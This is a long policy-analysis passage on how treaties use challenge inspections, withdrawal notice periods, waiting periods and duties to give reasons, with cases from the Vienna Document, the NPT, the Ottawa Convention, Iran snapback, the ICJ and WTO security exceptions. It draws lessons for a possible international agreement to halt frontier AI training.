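Observers also expected the refusal. Before the deadline passed, Alex Tiersky, an adviser at the US government's Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, told Defense News that it would be "extremely surprising" if Russia or Belarus met its commitments. He thought Russia was being unpredictable on purpose, to win either diplomatic concessions or an advantage in battle. Other governments could not tell from Russia's silence which of these it wanted.

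States can also refuse for mundane reasons. In 2000 Uzbekistan turned down two American requests for inspections, citing organizational problems, a shortage of resources and another inspection ten days earlier. Other states learn most from a missed deadline when answering is so easy and routine that honest governments nearly always do it. The same would be true of a channel between the United States and China for AI incidents. If either government could plausibly refuse a question to protect military or commercial secrets, the other would learn little from a refusal about whether it was hiding a training run.

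The procedure probably helped most with coordination. Every participating state receives the request, so all of them could see, without relying on anyone's secret intelligence, that Russia had missed the deadline. New START's duty to meet had the same advantage. Tiersky thought the requests were worth making because he expected them to expose the dishonesty of Russia's claims that others were to blame and to show that the other states had tried diplomacy.

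It is harder to show that any government changed its mind because Russia did not attend. The states that criticized Russia in February 2022 had already been worried for months. Western governments imposed wide-ranging sanctions in response to the invasion, which was evident without any procedural breach. The missed deadline may have helped governments explain their position at home, but Davis does not identify a decision that depended on it.

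Using the procedure to gather support also gives the accused state an excuse not to answer. Anthony counts 37 visits to Russia under the various military agreements in 2014. Russia complained that other states were using the measures to put pressure on one side of the conflict and to support Ukraine. Schmidt partly agrees, writing that Western countries used inspections in Ukraine early in the crisis as a political means of supporting its sovereignty, and that both sides misused some inspections to make one-sided statements. Belarus made a similar complaint in 2022. The excuse was weak, given what followed, but a peaceful state might also refuse to answer if it thought its reply would only be used for the next accusation.

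### The Vienna Document after the invasion

Russia suspended implementation of the document in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned it permanently in March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. In January 2023 it also told the OSCE it would not take part in the annual exchange of military data, as European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports.

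Zagorski (2024) described the document as "not operational amid the war in Ukraine". The German Foreign Office is more positive, pointing to the many inspections and other measures that continue elsewhere in the OSCE area, though Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the rules only in part. Both accounts can be true because the measures survive mainly among states that do not expect to fight each other. Graef (2025) still saw the OSCE as a possible place to reconsider the rules on announcing and observing exercises.

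The Forum for Security Co-operation was still meeting in May 2026, with Russia present. The Delegation of the Russian Federation's presentation to the Forum, *Special Military Operation to Demilitarize and Denazify Ukraine* (2026), announced a ceasefire for 8 and 9 May and gave weekly figures for the shelling of Russian territory.

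## Do waiting periods change what states do?

A fixed waiting period seems to change a government's course mainly when someone can offer it something before the period ends. In 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended its withdrawal with one day left, after talks with the United States. Ten years later it counted the days it had already waited towards the notice period and left almost at once. In 2025 the Baltic states waited the six months that the landmine ban required and left on schedule. That September, United Nations sanctions on Iran returned after a 30-day waiting period, despite meetings of foreign ministers and two votes in the Security Council.

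### A year's pause before war

William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, wanted governments to investigate a dispute before they fought over it. In 1914 he sent the Senate a comparison of twenty treaties based on this idea, according to The Commoner, the newspaper he had founded. The earliest, with El Salvador, dated from August 1913.

The UK government's *Treaty Between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914), the British version, required the two governments to refer any dispute that diplomacy failed to settle to a commission of five. Each government chose one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and they agreed on the fifth together. Neither could start a war until the commission had reported, normally within a year of declaring its investigation open. After that, both were free to act. The pause applied only to fighting,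 so a government could carry on with whatever had caused the dispute.

The treaties were hardly tested. *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, written during the First World War, predicted that they would prevent war between the United States and Britain, France or Russia. But the United States had no such treaty with Germany, which it fought from 1917. Governments almost never used the commissions afterwards. In a rare exception in 1992, a commission under the American treaty with Chile set the compensation for the murder of Orlando Letelier, a Chilean exile, in Washington in 1976.

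The Covenant of the League of Nations, which took effect in 1920, applied a similar rule to all League members. Under Article 12, they had to take any dangerous dispute to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and could not go to war until three months after the ruling or report. The Council had six months to write its report, so the whole wait could last nine months.

The League had some success in October 1925, when Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border incident. The Council reminded both governments of Article 12 and demanded a withdrawal, and Greece complied within days. But Greece was a small country facing united great powers. Italy, itself a great power, spent much of 1935 shipping troops to its East African colonies while the League discussed its dispute with Ethiopia. It invaded on 3 October. Four days later the Council found that Italy had gone to war in disregard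 of Article 12, and most members then imposed economic sanctions. The rule let them identify the aggressor quickly, but the sanctions did not cover oil, and Italy completed its conquest the following May.

### Notice before leaving a treaty

Modern treaties more often make a state wait before it leaves. Under the NPT's withdrawal clause, which is typical of arms control treaties, a party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events. Helfer (2012) notes in *Terminating Treaties* that such clauses are generally self-judging. Most other treaties require no reasons.

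The main data on notice periods come from Koremenos and Nau (2010). *Exit, No Exit* found exit clauses in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 agreements, but in fewer than half of the security agreements. Helfer reports that exit clauses most often require twelve or six months' notice. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most were longer.

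Where a treaty implies a right to leave but sets no notice period, the Vienna Convention requires twelve months' notice. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) reports that more than half of a later sample departs from that default. Notice periods in arms control treaties vary widely. Finke lists three months for New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, six for the first START treaty and twelve for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice but no reasons.

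Long notice periods are meant to stop states from withdrawing from a treaty and immediately doing what it bans. A departing state remains bound until the period ends and stays responsible for any breach it commits before then. Koremenos and Nau found longer periods in agreements that gave states more incentive to cheat, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). That paper also studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although such agreements were rare.

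This is much stronger evidence of what governments will accept than of how they behave once they want to leave. Peacock and colleagues mention that states do not always meet their obligations while they wait. Helfer cites 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but the total does not show how many other governments gave notice and then revoked it, which the Vienna Convention allows at any time before the notice takes effect.

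A long wait can also outlast the government that gave notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. No party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice then took another year to take effect. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined, and the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). But Trump had said in his 2017 speech that the United States would stop implementing the agreement at once, so the wait did more to preserve American membership than American climate policy. The three-year bar had expired by the time Trump withdrew again in his second term.

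### North Korea gives notice twice

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found signs that it was hiding some of its nuclear work and wanted to visit sites it had not declared. In its notice, North Korea gave as its reasons an allegedly threatening military exercise and the inspectors' supposed lack of objectivity (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005).

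The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. The Acronym Institute argues that the Council could have ordered the country to stay in the treaty until the dispute over its compliance was resolved. American and North Korean officials met to negotiate in New York on 2 June, ten days before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and North Korea suspended it on 11 June.

Further talks led to an agreement in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the United States promised fuel oil and help with two new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years. If the treaty had allowed immediate withdrawal, North Korea would have left before those talks began, and the United States would have had to persuade it to rejoin.

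The notice period was probably not the only cause of this bargain. Park's *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* gives much of the credit to the inspectors, because their evidence of violations made diplomacy and UN action possible. North Korea may also have intended to bargain from the start. RFE/RL describes a familiar pattern of brinkmanship in which North Korea announced its withdrawal and then won concessions on energy. If so, the three months gave other states a deadline for making an offer, and North Korea could halt the withdrawal once the offer was good enough.

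The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had only suspended its 1993 notice and had already served all but one day of the three months. SIPRI describes the announcement as revoking a ten-year "moratorium" on the withdrawal. The 1993 joint statement with the United States had helped North Korea make this argument, because it described the withdrawal as suspended for as long as North Korea considered necessary.

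The Security Council therefore had only one day to respond, and it did nothing then or in the following two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. The governments that keep the treaty's official records did not state whether the shortened notice was valid, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*. Some states, including the United States, still consider North Korea bound by the treaty. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) reported North Korea's statement that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons", but the country tested one in October 2006.

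So the same notice produced both the best and the worst result in this section. A drafter could close this loophole with one sentence requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the notice period from the first day. In 2003, that would have given other governments three months to make North Korea an offer or a threat, though it would not have kept the country in the treaty.

### Leaving the landmine ban

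The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, makes leaving harder than the NPT does. The departing state must give six months' notice and "a full explanation of the reasons". If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the convention. Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat presiding over the convention's meetings, expressed deep regret. In *Statement by the 22MSP President*, Ichikawa (2025) said that no party had decided to leave before. Finland and Poland gave notice later that summer.

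The notices all concerned the danger from Russia in some form. The United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) reproduces Estonia's text, which cited "the deteriorated security situation". The United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) records Lithuania's statement that regional security had fundamentally changed since the country joined the convention in 2003. The other parties could express regret, but they could not remove the reason for leaving. Russia could have removed it, but has never joined the convention.

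The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, six months after the notices. Finland's was due on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to the demining charity MAG. The delay had some effect on conduct. The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defence ministry said it would begin official talks on buying or making mines only after the withdrawal took effect. But news agencies were already reporting in July that Lithuania and Finland expected to start production the following year, so the six months seem to have postponed buying mines without putting the decision in doubt.

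The rule on armed conflict stops a government from dropping the ban during a war, when it is most tempted to use mines. It also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Had Russia attacked Lithuania in November 2025, before Lithuania's withdrawal took effect, Lithuania would have remained bound for the whole war. An AI halt agreement that barred withdrawal during a compliance dispute could likewise lead governments to leave at the first sign of a dispute, while they still could.

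Ukraine waited too long to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Its president said on 29 June 2025 that he had signed a decree to withdraw, according to the aid organization DanChurchAid, but a withdrawal could not take effect while Ukraine was at war. In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, a step the text does not provide for.

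### The 30-day clock on Iran

In Iran's case the clock ran towards a penalty. Under a 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The United States left in 2018, and from 2019 Iran increasingly exceeded the limits. Security Council Report (2025), an organization that follows the Council's work, describes how a party could bring the old UN sanctions back:

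1. A party that believed another was in "significant non-performance" could take the matter to a Joint Commission. The commission had up to 35 days to settle it, and the parties could also involve foreign ministers and an advisory board.
2. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. Council members had ten days to propose a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If none did, the Council's president had to propose one.
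4. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution within the 30 days, the sanctions returned.

The last step reversed the usual effect of a veto. Russia or China can normally block UN sanctions by voting against them. Here the Council had to vote to keep the sanctions off, so any permanent member could bring them back by voting no. Britain and France, two of the three governments accusing Iran, had that power.

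Those two and Germany, known as the E3, also gave an informal warning. On 8 August 2025 they wrote that they were prepared to start the process if Iran did not reach a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or "seize the opportunity of an extension" (quoted in Toumadje 2025, *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August*). They notified the Security Council on 28 August.

During the 30 days, Britain, France and Germany still offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. Its ambassador answered that Iran would "not negotiate under the pressure of threats", Iran International reported. Iran preferred a Russian and Chinese draft that would extend the 2015 arrangements for six months,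 until 18 April 2026, and only urged the parties to resume negotiations.

There was some progress. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical arrangements for inspections. By 19 September the E3's foreign ministers had met their Iranian counterpart twice, the French ambassador told the Council, according to The Jerusalem Post. That day the Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations.

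One week later the Council voted on the extension proposed by Russia and China, which Security Council Report covers in *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The United Nations reports that Pakistan's representative called "buying more time" critically important. The vote was again four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran. The sanctions returned the next night.

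More time would have helped the two sides unequally. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the E3's power to restore the sanctions would have expired with it. An extension would have preserved that power, but the Russian and Chinese draft asked nothing definite of Iran in return. The E3 therefore had to choose between restoring the sanctions in September and hoping for more cooperation by April. The inspection arrangement suggests that the deadline put some pressure on Iran. The 60-day ultimatum over the INF Treaty had similarly led Russia to offer to display its missile. In both cases the accusers judged the offer inadequate.

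### Did the E3 skip a step?

Iran, Russia and China argued that the E3 had never completed the dispute process in the nuclear deal and so had no right to notify the Security Council. The E3 replied that they had begun the process in January 2020 and had tried for years to settle the matter. The E3 had kept the process open in 2020 while talks continued, so the two sides could disagree about whether it had ever finished.

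By late August 2025 it was too late for them to start again. The commission's 35 days and the Council's 30 add up to 65, so they would have had to file a new complaint by 14 August to be sure of finishing before the resolution expired on 18 October. A complaint filed on 28 August could have run into November.

The wording of Resolution 2231 favoured the E3, because it let a party start the waiting period by reporting an issue that the party "believes" to be significant non-performance. E3 (2025) used the same verb in their statement of 29 August. But the resolution rested on an agreement that did require earlier steps, and no court was responsible for deciding whether the E3 had taken them. The Council went on to vote. In October Iran, Russia and China told the United Nations that they considered Resolution 2231 to have expired on schedule, so in their view the sanctions had never returned.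 Because a required step was in dispute, the E3 achieved only part of the result they wanted, since two of the Council's five permanent members rejected it.

North Korea counted days from ten years earlier to shorten a new waiting period, and the E3 relied on a complaint more than five years old to do the same. The cases differ in most other respects, but a treaty could prevent both arguments by stating how long a notice or complaint stays valid.

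Tribunals that hear claims by companies against foreign governments have more experience with skipped waiting periods. About 90 per cent of bilateral investment treaties require a company to wait, usually for six months, and try to settle first, as Ganesh (2017), in *Cooling off Period*, reports. The tribunals disagree about what follows if it does not:

- In a 2003 case against Pakistan, the tribunal treated a twelve-month wait as guidance and heard the claim anyway.
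- In a 2010 case against Ecuador, the company had filed four days after its first letter. It argued that talks would have been futile. The tribunal answered that the company had to try them first, and refused to hear the case.
- In a 1998 case against Canada, the company had waited five days. The tribunal heard the claim but ordered it to pay the costs that its haste had caused.

A security treaty with no tribunal has none of these remedies, so the other parties decide for themselves whether to accept an act that came too early.

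### When waiting opened a bargain

| Case | Length of the wait | Who could stop the clock | What happened during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935 | Up to nine months under Article 12 | Nobody. It ended three months after a ruling or report | Italy moved troops and attacked early |
| North Korea, 1993 | Three months | North Korea | Talks with the United States, then suspension with a day to go |
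| North Korea, 2003 | One day, by its own count | North Korea | The Security Council did nothing |
| United States and the Paris Agreement, 2017–2020 | More than three years from announcement to exit | The United States | The president lost an election the day before exit |
| Baltic states and the landmine ban, 2025 | Six months | Each departing state | Other parties expressed regret. All three left |
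| Sanctions on Iran, 2025 | 30 days | The Security Council, with nine votes and no veto | Meetings, an inspection arrangement and two failed votes |

Waiting led to a substantial bargain only in 1993. North Korea wanted things that the United States could supply, including fuel, reactors and direct talks, and it could stop the countdown by itself as soon as it was satisfied. The Baltic states could also have stopped the countdown alone, but nobody could offer them anything that would have made Russia less dangerous. Iran had things to trade, but it could not stop the countdown without the votes of governments that distrusted it.

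The stated reasons for an act may therefore help other governments decide whether to make use of a waiting period. If the reasons concern something that another party controls, such as a military exercise or access to a site, that party can try to change it. If a state says it is leaving an AI halt agreement because it is suspicious of a rival's data centre, the rival can offer to let it inspect the centre. If it says it is leaving because a country outside the agreement is catching up, the remaining parties can do much less to address its concern. Stated reasons can be insincere, though, as North Korea's complaint about biased inspectors probably was.

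A wait that only postpones an act can still have some value. For six months the Baltic states remained bound not to acquire mines, and other governments knew the exact date on which that would change. The harm from waiting depends on what the waiting state gives up. Lithuania lost six months of preparation for an attack, but no attack came in that time. Ethiopia, the target of the act that Article 12 was supposed to delay, got months of discussion while the invasion force assembled across the border.

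Six cases are far too few to estimate how often waiting periods work, and these six are famous partly because they went badly. They also leave out any government that considered leaving but decided against it before giving notice.

A longer waiting period does not necessarily lead to more bargaining. American and North Korean officials began their talks in the last ten days of a three-month period, and the Security Council held its final vote on Iran with about a day left. If negotiators wait until the deadline is near, the twelve months' notice in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* may produce little more negotiation than the six months in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) or the four months that Finke recommends.

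## Can a duty to give reasons be enforced when the state is its own judge?

A court can enforce a duty to give reasons even when the treaty leaves the state to judge its own security interests. In 2008 the International Court of Justice held that France had broken a treaty by refusing a request from Djibouti without giving reasons, even though France had the right to refuse. Djibouti gained little, because the refusal stood. Trade law can be stricter, and panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have checked whether a claimed emergency existed. Governments that raised tariffs to protect a struggling industry have often lost because they explained their decisions badly. But a government that loses at the WTO can now block the ruling by appealing to a body that has no members.

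### France's unexplained refusal

Bernard Borrel, a French judge working in Djibouti, died there in 1995, and French magistrates later investigated his death as a murder. In November 2004 Djibouti asked for a copy of their file under a 1986 convention on legal assistance. Article 2(c) lets a state refuse if it "considers" that helping would probably harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Article 17 requires the state to give reasons for any refusal.

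The investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused on 8 February 2005 to send the file. She wrote in an internal note that it contained declassified intelligence documents and that sending it abroad would endanger French interests and agents. Djibouti did not get the note. In June the French ambassador wrote that France was "not in a position to comply with this request" and gave no reason. Djibouti learned the judge's reasons in July 2007, when France filed its written defence at the ICJ.

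In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the ICJ considered France's refusal separately from its failure to give reasons. The Court accepted that Article 2 gave France "a very considerable discretion" but held that France had to use it in good faith. In practice, France's reasons had to fall within the grounds that Article 2 allows, and the person who made the decision had to have authority under French law. The Court found that France met both requirements.

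This is a lenient test. The Court never saw the file. It noted that Judge Clément had not explained why France could not send part of the file with passages blacked out. It learned only from France's pleadings that the secret material ran through the whole file, and it does not seem to have questioned this. A government that invented a suitable security reason would probably pass the test, though one that gave the wrong kind of reason, such as irritation with Djibouti, would fail.

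The Court was stricter about Article 17. It rejected France's arguments that Djibouti had already known the grounds and had received the reasons during the lawsuit. France also said it had sent a letter on 31 May 2005 that cited Article 2(c), but it could not prove this. The Court added that citing the article would not have been enough, because "some brief further explanation was called for". An explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request to avoid the problem. If Djibouti had known about the intelligence documents in 2005, it could have asked for the rest of the file then.

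Djibouti argued that a refusal without reasons was invalid. The ICJ disagreed, because the two articles set separate obligations and the parties would have said so expressly if one depended on the other. France therefore did not have to hand anything over. According to the Court's own summary, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), the finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction for Djibouti. The Court did not order France to publish the reasons, since they were already public.

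Drafters who want a stronger duty can specify that an unexplained decision has no legal effect. An AI halt agreement could provide, for example, that a party's suspension begins only when it has filed its reasons. The parties would also have to accept a court's jurisdiction in advance. The ICJ could hear Djibouti's case against France only because France consented to the court's jurisdiction after Djibouti had applied.

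### Who judges what under the GATT security exception

The best-known self-judging clause in trade law is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), reprinted in Jean Monnet Program (2025). It allows a WTO member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(a) also lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm those interests.

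No WTO panel had ruled on the clause in Article XXI before 2019, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note. The dispute began when Russia restricted Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From 2016, lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia without special permission. Russia argued that it alone could judge whether Article XXI covered these measures. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review Russia's claim.

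In its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel decided that "which it considers" applies to some parts of the clause and not to others:

| Question | Who decides | What the panel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency, and did the state act during it? | The panel | The evidence |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | Whether the state describes them in good faith, and clearly enough to show that they are genuine |
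| Do the measures have anything to do with those interests? | The state, within limits | Whether the connection is at least plausible |
| Are the measures necessary? | The state | Nothing |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It found one between Russia and Ukraine from 2014, based on United Nations resolutions and other countries' sanctions on Russia. It considered blame irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis that it had helped to create by annexing Crimea. If an AI halt agreement copied this clause, a government could provoke a crisis and then cite it as a reason to resume training.

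The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific a state must be about the interests at stake. Russia said very little. It first referred to an emergency in 2014 that Ukraine knew about. Later it asked a "hypothetical question" about a country whose neighbour had unrest near the border, had lost control of that border and was sending refugees across it. When the panel asked how closely this matched the real situation, Russia's representative said Russia had used a hypothetical to avoid giving information it could not disclose. He pointed instead to a report Ukraine had submitted to the WTO, which mentioned Crimea and the fighting in the east.

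The panel called Russia's description "minimally satisfactory in these circumstances". Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were really retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that they were a direct response to that agreement, but thought the agreement was closely connected to the crisis. It therefore found it not implausible that Russia had acted to protect its security, and ruled in Russia's favour.

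Russia could be vague because the conflict was public knowledge. A government that accused a rival of secretly training an AI system would have no such public facts to cite. Under the panel's approach, it would have to explain more, although its evidence might come from intelligence sources it wanted to protect.

### The rulings against the United States

In 2018 the United States imposed extra tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. The same three panelists heard all four cases, and Alexander (2023) notes that their December 2022 reports have the same holding on Article XXI.

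The American exhibits included statements from a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and a summit of the G7 group of large economies, both expressing concern that the world had too much capacity to make steel. In the report on China's complaint, WTO (2022), the panel did not find that this excess capacity amounted to an emergency in international relations. The tariffs broke American commitments, and Article XXI did not excuse them.

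Later that month another panel ruled on an American requirement that goods made in Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had introduced it after China passed a national security law for the territory. The panel held in WTO (2022) that the United States had not demonstrated an emergency.

The United States mainly argued that no panel could ask these questions. In the labelling case, the *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021) from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) called a state's view of its essential security "an inherently political and subjective judgment". After the steel rulings, USTR (2022) said that the United States had maintained for over 70 years that WTO dispute settlement could not review national security issues. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US ‘Made in China’ labeling on Hong Kong goods* reports that the United States did not plan to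 change the labelling rule.

The American argument has some merit, since trade lawyers have no special skill in judging threats to a country. But if each government also decided whether an emergency existed, the three categories in Article XXI would not limit what governments could do. The WTO panel in Russia's case had warned that a state might relabel ordinary trade interests as "essential security interests", and a dispute about surplus steel is close to what the panel described.

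### A request to report security measures

During the Falklands War of 1982, the European Community, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. That November, GATT members adopted the *Decision Concerning Article XXI of the General Agreement* (1982), which set guidelines for using the treaty's security exception. Under the decision, members "should be informed to the fullest extent possible" of trade measures that a government takes for security reasons, though the government may still withhold sensitive information. The decision sets no deadline for informing members, does not call for reasons and provides no penalty for failing to inform them.

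Ukraine told the WTO panel in the transit dispute that Russia had not reported any of the disputed measures under this decision. The panel mentioned this in a footnote, and Russia still won. One case cannot show how often governments comply. An unreported measure is also not necessarily secret, because traders soon discover a new tariff or a closed border.

WTO members also neglect reporting duties that do bind them. Members must report their subsidies every two years, but British figures cited in USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) show that 113 of them, more than two-thirds of the total, had not sent their 2025 report by the last committee meeting of that year. About half had not sent the ones for 2021 or 2023. USTR thinks the incentives are too weak, since members that don't report face only criticism from other members. Members are unlikely to comply more often with a request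 that uses "should" and covers more sensitive subjects.

### Safeguards, where the reasons come first

A safeguard is a temporary tariff or quota that protects an industry from a surge in imports. As with a security measure, the government decides for itself whether to act. But the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards requires it to investigate first, hear the affected companies and publish a report with reasoned conclusions on every relevant issue of fact and law. If another member complains, a panel examines that report. The government generally cannot make up for a poor report by offering better reasons during the dispute.

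The WTO's duty to explain safeguards is demanding. President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel in March 2002. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, ruled against them, partly because American investigators had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments had increased imports of each product. Bush lifted the tariffs the next month, though the European Union's threat to retaliate probably also mattered. The United States had already lost cases over its safeguards on wheat gluten, lamb and steel pipe, partly because of gaps in its explanations.

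Before 2021, nearly every safeguard that a complainant challenged through to a ruling failed on at least one point. In 2021 a panel rejected all of China's claims against American tariffs on solar panels, which shows that a government can meet the standard.

The agreement also lets a government act on a preliminary finding for up to 200 days, while it completes the investigation, if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. The government should refund the tariffs if the full investigation does not support them. A similar rule in an AI halt agreement could let a state suspend its obligations at once, but end the suspension unless the state then gave a full explanation. The state would still keep whatever it had learned from training by then.

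The United States' 2018 steel tariffs exposed a weakness in this system. Raja (2022), in *Trade*, reports that the complainants argued the tariffs were really safeguards, which would have triggered the duty to investigate and publish. But the Agreement on Safeguards does not cover measures that a government takes under a different GATT provision, and the WTO panel held that it did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. The United States avoided the stricter procedure by calling its tariffs a security measure. If a treaty gives governments two routes to the same act, a reason-giving duty has to cover both, or governments will tend to choose the route without it.

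### Four questions a reviewer can ask

These cases fit on a scale of four questions, from the easiest for a government to satisfy to the hardest.

| Question | Where a court or panel asked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state give reasons? | France's letter to Djibouti | France gave none and broke the treaty |
| Are the reasons intelligible? | The letter France said it had sent; Russia's account of its security interests | Citing an article would have been too little. Russia's hints were just enough |
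| Are they plausible? | France's concern about intelligence documents; the link between Russia's restrictions and the conflict | Both states passed |
| Does the evidence support them? | The emergencies claimed by Russia and the United States; safeguards | Russia passed. The United States failed on steel and on Hong Kong labels. Most safeguards failed |

France's case fits the third row only loosely, because the ICJ asked whether France's reason was of a permitted kind and did not discuss how likely the harm was. The 1982 decision is not on the scale because it does not call for reasons.

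Russia appears in three rows because the panel was strict about facts that outsiders could check and lenient about Russia's own view of its interests. A reviewer under an AI halt agreement could do the same, for example by asking for evidence that a training run had passed the FLOP limit but asking only whether the accuser's response was plausible.

The first two questions hardly need a court, because any party can see whether a letter arrived and whether it contains an explanation. But a dishonest government with good lawyers can satisfy both, and probably the third as well. Only the fourth is likely to expose the dishonesty, and answering it requires a reviewer with access to the evidence.

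### What remains enforceable without an appeals body

A WTO panel's ruling becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments to it. Russia's case finished before then, in April 2019. The United States appealed the four steel rulings, which put them on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

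Five other complaints about the steel and aluminium tariffs also produced no binding ruling, so none of the nine did. Japan's trade ministry, METI, records that Canada and Mexico settled in 2019 and India in 2023. The European Union and the United States agreed to move their case to arbitration and then pause it indefinitely. Russia's complaint had not led to a report when the ministry wrote.

Panels can still hear cases and publish their findings, and a losing government can choose to accept them. Some members, including the European Union, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. The duty to give reasons is therefore enforceable mainly against governments that have consented to enforcement.

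### Proposals to end the review, and to reward reporting

The United States wants the other members to adopt its reading of Article XXI. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed an official interpretation that would have left security judgments to each state. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) explains that the administration also pointed affected countries to a "non-violation" claim, in which a country argues that a measure has deprived it of benefits it was entitled to expect, even if the measure broke no rule. The state that imposed the measure would not have to defend its reasons. If the claim succeeded, that state could keep the measure, but the two countries would have to rebalance their trade commitments.

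The Trump administration's March 2026 version does not mention this remedy in its section on security. USTR proposes that each member decide for itself both whether a measure is necessary and whether an emergency exists. A panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception, which would remove all four questions. USTR argues that such lawsuits are futile because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. American conduct since 2022 supports this prediction, but the United States helped make it true by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

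USTR (2025) also supports a European Union idea that "notified measures should enjoy better treatment than non-notified measures". A member that failed to report a measure would first get a chance to do so. If it still did not, members harmed by the measure could protect themselves in proportion to the harm. An earlier American plan, which USTR traces to 2017, called for administrative measures against members that persistently fail to report, but it was not welcome.

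USTR does not suggest applying this principle to security measures, but a treaty could do so. Each state would remain the judge of its own security, but would lose the protection of the exception if it did not report what it had done and why. The duty would then have the consequence it lacked in Djibouti's case, and the other parties could apply that consequence without deciding whether the reasons were good.

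Neither American proposal is close to becoming law. An official interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's members. In May 2026, the American ambassador said that members "could not deliver on key outcomes" when their ministers met in Cameroon that March (Barloon 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*).

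## Does having to justify a decision restrain a state or only supply excuses?

A duty to justify a decision probably restrains a government most when officials must explain themselves before deciding, to someone who can refuse them something. Early in 2026 Britain refused to let the United States use British bases for its first strikes on Iran, reportedly because of legal advice. The United States attacked anyway, and explained itself to the United Nations ten days later in a letter that named no targets. Letters like this are the main public record of how states justify force, but they cannot show how often the need for a justification stopped an attack, because a state that decides not to attack does not send one.

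### How explaining could restrain a government

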